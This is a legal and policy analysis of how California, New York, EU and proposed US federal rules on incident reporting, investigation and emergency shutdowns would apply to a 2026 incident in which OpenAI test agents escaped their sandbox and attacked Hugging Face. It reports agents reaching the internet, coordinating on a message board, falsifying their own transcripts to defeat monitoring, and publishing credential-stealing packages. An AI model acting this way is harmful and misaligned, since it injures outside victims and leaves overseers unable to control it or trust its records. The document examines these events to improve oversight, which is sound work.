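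METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it will be for verifiers to be independent. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A verifier that has to read tens of thousands of messages may have no practical alternative to AI tools, but it would be more independent if it could pay for them itself and choose another company's model.

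The White House accord also relies on outside auditors, and it covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it was voluntary. The companies don't have to wait until 2028, as they do under the Illinois law, but a company would not break any law by ignoring its auditor.

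### A company's own plan, a state standard, or approval before release

The main choice for a legislator is who decides what counts as safe enough. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 let the company decide, then require it to follow its own plan. Supporters can argue that nobody knows enough yet to write good detailed rules. A regulator that tried in 2024 might have concentrated on what a chatbot could tell a terrorist and never thought about 1,200 agents finding a shared message board. Companies can revise their plans as their models change, and publication lets outsiders compare the plans and criticise weak ones. Requiring companies to follow their plans also makes their voluntary promises legally binding.

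A law that requires developers to follow their own safety plans gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a careful company takes on more legal risk than a careless one. A developer that promises to isolate every dangerous test breaks the law if it fails to do so once, while a competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate isolation" has probably complied.

A state standard would remove that advantage by applying the same minimum to everyone. California's expert group recommended one in November 2026, along with independent testing both during training and before release, according to Random Lengths News. The EU partly has such a standard. Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks whatever their own plans contain, but the Code lets them choose the acceptable level of risk. A state standard also needs officials who know what to require. Shavell's objection to a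 single standard for every company applies too, though it matters less for basic precautions that almost every developer would need, such as cutting off internet access during a hacking test.

Approval before release is the strictest option, and the only one that would let a regulator stop a dangerous product from reaching the public. The argument for it is strongest for harms that nobody could repair or pay for. But AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering tests that aviation authorities can use to certify new aircraft. Approval based on poor tests would mostly delay safe models and could give false confidence in dangerous ones. Even SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did not require approval. They banned unreasonably risky models but let each developer make the first judgement about its own.

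For now, the best combination seems to be a state standard for a few well-understood precautions on top of the companies' own plans. The standard would not require officials to predict every way an agent might fail, and companies could not weaken it by rewriting their plans. Requiring approval before release would also not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

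### Whether any duty covered the tests of July 2026

Only SB 53 and the AI Act were in force in July. The RAISE Act and SB 315 had not taken effect, and the companies signed the White House accord two months later.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for its research model. A developer must publish one when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so Anthropic and Meta would not have triggered the duty just by having Irregular build their test environments. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, and would have had to publish a report when it did. But that report covers the released product's intended uses and the company's risk assessments, and need not describe how the company will run later tests with the safeguards off.

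The framework duty applied to unreleased models, including the research model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed that figure. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from "internal use", including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, which is close to what happened in July. OpenAI was therefore very likely legally required to have a plan for such an event and to follow it. Whether it broke that duty depends on what it promised in its plan.

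OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a test is part of developing a model, not an internal use of it. SB 53 gives this argument some support, because it doesn't define internal use and its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. But the better reading is that running thousands of agents for days is use, whatever the purpose. A legislature worried about models escaping oversight is unlikely to have meant to exempt the runs in which they are most likely to try.

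The other, stronger reply is that nobody could have foreseen more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. The agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack, which is a kind of conduct the law lists, but the damage was far below the threshold. A prosecutor would have to show that the same agents might foreseeably have done something much worse. The warnings between May and early July would help show this, because by then OpenAI had evidence that its isolation was failing.

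The quarterly summaries probably wouldn't have helped either. A large developer has to send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it never assessed the risk of agents escaping from a cyber test, it would have no assessment of that risk to summarise. Quarterly reports are also too infrequent to warn anyone about an attack that ends within three days.

The AI Act is weaker here because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it almost certainly did not cover the research model. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that means deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had intended its test to stay isolated. The Act is more likely to have covered GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market, because a provider's duty to reduce systemic risk extends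 to risks from developing and using the model. The Act's safety duties may therefore have applied only to the less destructive of the two models involved in the attack.

SB 1047 would have done somewhat more. It too would have been lenient toward tests, because its duty to assess a model before use exempted training and reasonable evaluation. But it would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before training began. OpenAI already had that ability in July, so the shutdown requirement alone would not have prevented the attack. A protocol specifying who had to stop a run after an alert like the one on 27 June might have prevented it.

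If the same test took place in 2028, OpenAI would also be on two state registers, and an auditor would examine its controls once a year. An auditor could notice that the staff had no clear instructions for such alerts, or that the company kept restarting tests after its barriers had failed. An annual audit would not catch the escape itself, so its value depends on finding such weaknesses well beforehand.

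### How the thresholds leave internal use partly uncovered

Duties that take effect when a model is released made sense when the main danger was what customers might do with it, but they leave a gap when a model can cause harm from inside the company. The gap matters especially because a developer's most capable model may be used internally for months before customers see it. During that time, the public gets no transparency report on the model, and the state receives only confidential summaries of whatever assessments the company has made.

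The revenue threshold creates a second gap, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a powerful model without selling anything. The California committee proposed a threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to protect smaller start-ups, and the legislature settled on $500 million. A company that used its best model only internally could stay below the threshold for as long as investors funded it. Under SB 53 it would still have to report critical safety incidents, publish a basic report when it released a model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework or have to send California anything about its internal use.

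The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion limits what a covered company must plan for. A developer can comply without considering how its agents might rob or damage one company at a time. Yet these smaller break-ins are the most likely incidents, and a developer that planned for them would find many of the same weaknesses that could lead to a catastrophe.

Computing thresholds can also miss capable models. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less computing power. The original RAISE Act defined distillation, but the amended version doesn't. SB 53 counts the computing power used to modify an existing model, which covers further training but doesn't clearly cover a new, smaller model trained on the old one's output.

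### The developers' case against wider duties

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, opposed SB 53 even in its limited form. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups said in 2025 that they would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it. Critics of AI regulation argue that there is too little evidence to justify rules and that premature rules could stifle innovation.

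That argument was always weaker for sudden harms, and it has weakened further since July. The break-ins are direct evidence that internal tests can injure outsiders, and most of that evidence came from the companies that ran the tests.

Developers have a better argument against requiring a regulator's approval or a public report for every test. They have to find out what a model can do before they can make it safe, and sometimes that means removing its safeguards and giving it a realistic target. If each of these tests needed approval or a report, companies would run fewer of them and learn less, and they might release models whose dangers they had not measured. Publishing details of an unreleased model's hacking abilities could also help attackers and competitors. The exemption for evaluation in the definition of "deploy" has a sensible purpose too, since without it a company would trigger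 its release duties every time it asked an outside expert to look for problems.

These are good reasons not to require permission for each test, but they don't justify leaving the safety of tests to the company alone. Developers could be required to isolate the test environment, have someone outside the test team check the isolation, monitor the agents while they run, and stop the test if they get out. These duties would not prevent a developer from measuring anything, and they would have applied to all three companies in 2026, whether or not they planned to release the models. Compliance would take time and money, and a persistent agent might still get out. But OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, almost seven weeks before the attack. A rule requiring the company to stop its cyber tests until an outsider had confirmed the repair would have had a good chance of preventing the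 attack.

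## Reporting and investigating an incident

OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face one day after learning that its own agents were responsible. It also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Probably no law required it to do either. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the attack probably didn't qualify. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the state announcement in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

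### Detection

No reporting deadline now in law starts before the developer has at least some reason to suspect an incident, and California's runs from the day the developer discovers one. Anthropic's earliest known break-in took place in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August, so even a one-hour deadline would have left the state uninformed for about seven months.

LawAI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without such a duty, a shorter reporting deadline mostly burdens the companies that look for incidents.

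Victims can sometimes report an incident before the developer does. California and New York both require a state office to accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in to California by 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. The state could have identified them only if OpenAI had separately reported that its agents were escaping from their test environment, and OpenAI had no clear duty to do so. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but lets it ignore reports from the public.

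Contractors may also discover incidents. Irregular built the test environments at Anthropic and Meta, but SB 53 places the reporting duty only on frontier developers. If a contractor discovers a break-in and doesn't tell the developer, the developer's reporting period may never begin.

### Whether the event is reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in the text that AGORA reproduces:

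- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a term that the law ties to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

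The loss-of-control category therefore requires death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it fell outside this category even if OpenAI had little control over its agents.

Only the deception category might have covered the attack. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, as LawAI notes, and this looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. But the deception must also take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

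SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests meant to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is harder to determine whether the agents demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI argues that a developer can't judge this with confidence. OpenAI could argue that the damage was limited, and the state could reply that 700 agents attacked an outside company together.

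The duty also applies only to models above SB 53's computing threshold, which the research model may not have reached. A developer in OpenAI's position could have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report.

The legislature had considered a much broader definition. In the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, loss of control was reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property". Stolen weights were reportable even if nobody was hurt, and deception was reportable even if it did not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk. That draft would very likely have covered the attack, since Hugging Face had to repair systems and replace credentials. A later analysis by the same committee contains the narrower wording that became law.

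The narrow definition also weakens SB 53's emergency rule. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. If an agent took control of a hospital's systems and had not yet hurt a patient, the event would not meet the loss-of-control definition. Unless it fell under the deception category, the 24-hour duty might not apply until somebody was injured.

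New York's RAISE Act, as amended, contains the same four categories and 24-hour rule, according to the New York State Senate's text. It will have the same gaps when it takes effect in January 2027.

LawAI would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. The requirement would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. These events are easier to identify than "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of opinion. A company can observe, for example, whether an agent has left its test environment.

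California seems to be moving in this direction. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they need legislation to take effect.

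### The European definition and the RubyGems incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment".

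LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they later added the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Of its four parts, only harm to property could plausibly describe the attack on Hugging Face. But "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report.

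The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. One of its examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can therefore be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly caused. Based on these texts, there is a good case that the attack was reportable, but neither text binds a court, and the Commission has not defined how serious a breach must be.

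Like the Act's safety duties, the reporting duty mainly applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face, but never meant to release the research model. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to trigger the duty, and that the report had to cover the research model too because it was the main attacker. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting.

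The AI Office may already have missed a warning because of this uncertainty. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that the unclear definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. That is plausible, but OpenAI may instead have thought the incident was not serious enough, or may not have understood it in time.

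LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to say whether near misses do. It would also extend the reporting duty to models used only internally whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect within the EU, although it is unsure whether the current Act allows this.

### When the deadline starts and ends

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Governor Hochul proposed the same deadline for New York, but legislators secured a shorter one, according to City & State (2025). Developers there will have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the second test, a company can't postpone its deadline by delaying its determination that an incident occurred.

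The EU's Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The deadline is probably shorter for a cyberattack than for a death because an attack can spread to new victims while the company investigates.

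OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July. Each deadline in the table runs from that date, assuming that the attack was reportable and, for New York, that the RAISE Act was already in force.

| | Time allowed for the first report | Last lawful day |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 4 August |
| Code of Practice | 5 days from awareness, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
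| RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 23 July |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed day |

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI could have reported it 22 days after it ended and still complied with SB 53. New York's shorter deadline would have expired ten days after the attack. Late discovery explains only part of the delay. Even if OpenAI had understood what was happening on 11 July, New York's deadline would have been 14 July, the Code's 16 July, and California's 26 July, all after the attack ended. Of the deadlines under discussion, only the 48-hour deadline that California's experts proposed in November would have expired before the attack ended, on its last day.

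A report to a government office is therefore unlikely to stop a sudden attack. It could help prevent the next one, and for that purpose the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. By around 26 May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents gaining internet access. If that had been reportable, even California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

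Faster reporting would have mattered more for the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI found agents messaging one another. If the definition of an incident had been broad enough, New York's deadline would have required a report by 30 June, while California's would have allowed one as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The state would also have had to understand the report, and OpenAI's own staff let the test continue despite having the same information.

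### The case against early and broad reporting

Early reports are often wrong. In July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers, and Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on an operational failure. By September, both explanations looked incomplete or mistaken. An agency that had acted on them might have told developers to hide their answer keys and check their network settings, while paying too little attention to models that continued despite signs that the victim was real.

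A short deadline also leaves the engineers and lawyers who must prepare the report with less time to help contain the incident. OpenAI did not halt the research model until 25 July, two days after the New York deadline would have passed, and on 29 July it shut down the last version it had missed.

A broad definition of a reportable incident could overwhelm an agency. An initial filter in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the company eventually identified four serious incidents. Models get around minor restrictions much more often than they break into companies. If the law required a report each time a model did either, an agency could receive thousands of trivial reports, and an official reading them might dismiss the important one, as OpenAI's on-call staff did.

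Reports can also reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. According to KQED, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Anyone who learned of the flaw before OpenAI fixed it could have used it too. A government office that collected many such descriptions would itself become an attractive target.

These objections mostly concern what a first report should contain and who should see it, and are weaker as arguments for letting companies wait. A developer can send a short, confidential notice within days, say what it doesn't know, and correct the notice later. The Code of Practice works roughly like this. Signatories update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If OpenAI resolved the July incident when it shut down the last version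 of the research model, its final report was due by 27 September.

SB 53 gives a developer as long as 15 days to report an incident, yet requires little detail. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may send a correction but doesn't have to.

To keep the volume of reports manageable, developers could report incidents on different schedules depending on their severity. Escapes onto the internet and attacks on outside companies are rare enough to report at once. Developers could summarise less serious evasions every few months, which would still let an agency see whether they were becoming more common.

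### Preserving the evidence

Containing an incident can destroy the evidence of it. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face replaced credentials and rebuilt clusters of machines after the attack. Rebuilding a machine makes it safer, but investigators lose whatever the agents left on it unless someone copies its contents first.

SB 53 doesn't address whether developers must keep evidence of an incident. Its five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of documents that a developer publishes, and does not mention incident logs. LawAI proposes that California require developers to keep this evidence for five years. The Code of Practice already asks signatories to keep their incident documentation for that long.

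Keeping records for five years won't help if they are false. An agent that can edit its own transcript can mislead the people who later rely on it, and some of OpenAI's agents succeeded in doing so. A useful preservation rule would therefore require developers, before any incident, to keep logs where the agents under test can't reach them. Aircraft have flight recorders for a similar reason, since the crew may misremember what happened or may not survive.

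### Who can investigate

California's Office of Emergency Services must review a developer's report, but according to LawAI, SB 53 does not let the office require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state's Department of Justice has general investigative powers, which it could use if it suspected that a company had broken the law. The EU's AI Office is better able to investigate because the AI Act allows it to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, though the Commission could not enforce these powers until August 2026.

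The most detailed outside account of the July attack came from METR and Redwood Research, which had no legal powers. They spent a short time on OpenAI's premises and saw only what OpenAI let them see, and METR used AI tools for much of the reading.

METR's investigation was useful because it corrected OpenAI's first explanation of what the agents were trying to do. Readers could not have found that error from OpenAI's July statement alone. But METR concentrated on the agents' behaviour, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own report to know why staff let the test continue in June and how they responded to the outage in July. Investigators with legal powers could have questioned those employees under oath.

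Voluntary access also gives investigators who hope to be invited back a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company with more to hide than OpenAI could refuse an investigation. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, argued in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

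### The accident-board model

Aviation offers a well-tested alternative. In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the Board takes charge of them. The Board can enter the site, test the wreckage, and compel people to hand over documents and testify. It then publishes its findings on the probable cause.

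The National Transportation Safety Board can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated the Board from the department in the 1970s, so the Board can say that the FAA's rules or inspections contributed to a crash. The Board can only make recommendations, but the department has to answer them in writing within 90 days.

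The Board also keeps fact-finding apart from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion fault or liability. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use the Board's reports as evidence, although they can obtain its investigators' factual records. This restriction is meant to encourage engineers to speak more openly, since the report can't be used against their employer in such a lawsuit. If the authorities find that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the Federal Bureau of Investigation takes the lead.

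Much of aviation's approach would suit AI incidents. Serious ones are still few enough for a small team to investigate, and several developers share contractors and methods, so a finding about one would often help the others. The Code already provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also borrowing aviation's protection for those who report, possibly through a "safe harbor" that would shield them from sanctions. Such protection should cover the act of reporting and the contents of the report. If it also excused the conduct behind the incident, a reckless developer could escape punishment just by reporting it.

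The separation would be harder to maintain for AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week the state published its November recommendations, according to CalMatters. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to tell its engineers to say little, even to an investigator who can't punish it. Victims also need to know what happened to claim compensation, so a board that kept its evidence secret would protect developers at the victims' expense. The American compromise, which allows the facts into court but excludes the Board's conclusions, seems preferable.

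A board would need technical help from the companies it investigates. The NTSB needs the same help, so it lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations but excludes their lawyers and insurers. An AI board would depend even more on the developer, because few outsiders know how a frontier model was trained or have the computing power to rerun an incident. Its investigations would also be slow. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes a report, and an AI board would have to do so routinely.

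Incident investigators need legal powers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up after a 2021 order by President Biden, investigated major hacks but could not compel anyone to cooperate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

The California proposals would assign investigations to the Office of Emergency Services rather than a separate accident board. The office would have to investigate after each emergency shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That requirement would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI shut down its agents without an order. The office would also be examining the effects of the state's own intervention, a conflict of interest that Congress avoided by separating the NTSB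 from the FAA. LawAI's plan would let the office investigate incidents without waiting for a shutdown order, compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

### Publishing the findings

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public gets an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, beginning in 2027. New York's annual reports will begin a year later. Because there are only a few frontier developers, such a report will either make the company easy to identify or contain too little detail to be useful.

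Neither law provides for warning other developers, so similar incidents at other companies could go undetected for longer, or altogether. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because OpenAI's public disclosure prompted it to search in July. If OpenAI had instead sent California a confidential report on the last day the law allowed, Anthropic might not have started looking until well into August, if at all.

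LawAI recommends letting the state send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness, and publish anonymous findings quickly when they are urgent. With that power, the state could have told every customer of Irregular to check its test environments as soon as Anthropic found the open internet connection. It could have done so without revealing details that attackers could use or waiting for anyone to decide who was at fault. The AI Act already allows European regulators to share some confidential information with their American counterparts, so they could also send alerts across borders.

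## Government power to stop an AI system

No American statute expressly lets an official order a company to switch off a dangerous AI model. OpenAI itself chose when to halt its research model, and did so on 25 July 2026, five days after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary make that decision.

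A legislature that authorizes stop orders has to decide who can issue them, what evidence they require, whether they cover training and internal use or only public access, how long they last, how soon a judge can review them, and what happens to a company that disobeys. An order that one official can issue within an hour on thin evidence has the best chance of interrupting a sudden harm, but it is also the easiest to get wrong or misuse.

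### Powers that governments already have

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is worded as a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

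Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can close the case if the company makes binding commitments. This process suits a long disagreement about safety testing better than an attack in progress. The Commission's power also covers only the market, so it could cut European customers off from GPT-5.6 Sol but could not order OpenAI to stop running an unreleased research model in its own data centres.

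The United States has already used a law written for another purpose to take two AI models offline. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were unavailable from 12 to 30 June 2026. The Commerce Department had restricted them under its export-control powers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

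The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The permitted grounds are national security and foreign policy, so the department does not have to show that a model has escaped control or hurt anyone. The law ordinarily does not apply to an American company that serves only Americans. But if a company sells access over the internet and cannot quickly sort its customers by nationality, a licence requirement may force it to close the service to everyone.

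An export restriction used as a stop order carries severe penalties and has few safeguards. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual court review of government agencies, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. The Act also does not make restrictions expire after a short period. The June suspension lasted 18 days, but the Act did not require it to end then.

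### What the federal proposals would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, the power to stop an AI system. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

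Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has an emergency section that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers much more than shutdowns, including safety frameworks and audits.

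Anthropic has privately circulated a third bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill uses nearly the same threshold but requires the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

| | Who decides | What the government must show | What it can stop | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
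| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate | Access to the EU market | After the decision |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy grounds | Exports and sharing with foreigners | Very limited |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a covered incident has occurred | Running the model and access to it | After the order |
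| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use | Only after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties | Release or use | Before the order |

The two House bills differ most in when the Secretary could act. H.R. 9917 requires an incident to have happened already, so a warning alone would not be enough. That is a serious weakness if the first incident is also the worst one. The FRONTIER Act allows an order before any harm, but only if the Secretary predicts a catastrophe.

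That prediction may be easier to make than it sounds. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under this wording, the risk could be present while the disaster is still months away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, because otherwise the word would add almost nothing.

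The FRONTIER Act also requires more evidence for longer orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without first warning the company if there is no time. This order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

An official can reasonably order a shutdown on weak evidence if the order ends soon. Suppose that shutting down a model costs its developer and customers $50 million a week, and that the shutdown would prevent an attack costing $1 billion. A one-week order is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 5%. A ten-week order costs $500 million, so the chance would have to be above 50%.

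Under H.R. 9917, an order would last until the Secretary or a court lifted it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act gives a company stronger hearing rights but slower access to a judge. The Secretary must hold a hearing if the company applies within 10 days, must show the company the evidence, and bears the burden of justifying the order. But no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issued a final one, no judge would decide whether the facts had supported the provisional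 order.

Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring the government to go to a judge first. This need not be slow, since federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. Evidence is the harder problem, because the Commerce Department might have very little to show a judge in the first hours of an incident. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

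The penalties also need to be large enough to deter companies from defying orders. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. It could defy an order under H.R. 9917, pay the maximum fine of $20 million a day and keep almost two-thirds of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is only $10 million a day, but an executive couldn't treat its penalties as just a business expense, because anyone who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

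### How the triggers fit the Hugging Face attack

None of these powers could have stopped the attack. It ended on 13 July, and no official could have known to send an order to OpenAI before 20 July, when the company discovered that the agents were its own. An order could still have helped over the next nine days, because OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model until 29 July. An order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions of a model unless it provides otherwise, so it would have given OpenAI a legal reason to look for that version sooner.

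H.R. 9917 would probably not have allowed an order, because it counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

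The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack, but the text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in it. The sponsors therefore probably meant the exclusion for ordinary laboratory tests, in which a model misbehaves and nobody outside the company notices.

The government would still have had two arguments for applying the bill. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. The agents also attacked Hugging Face's live systems, which were not part of any test. The first argument is incomplete because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The second is stronger, but a Secretary shouldn't have to win a dispute over what "outside" means during an emergency.

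OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, but the bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, every new model is exempt until at least the following year, even though people understand new models least. The Secretary could correct this in the annual updates to definitions that the bill requires.

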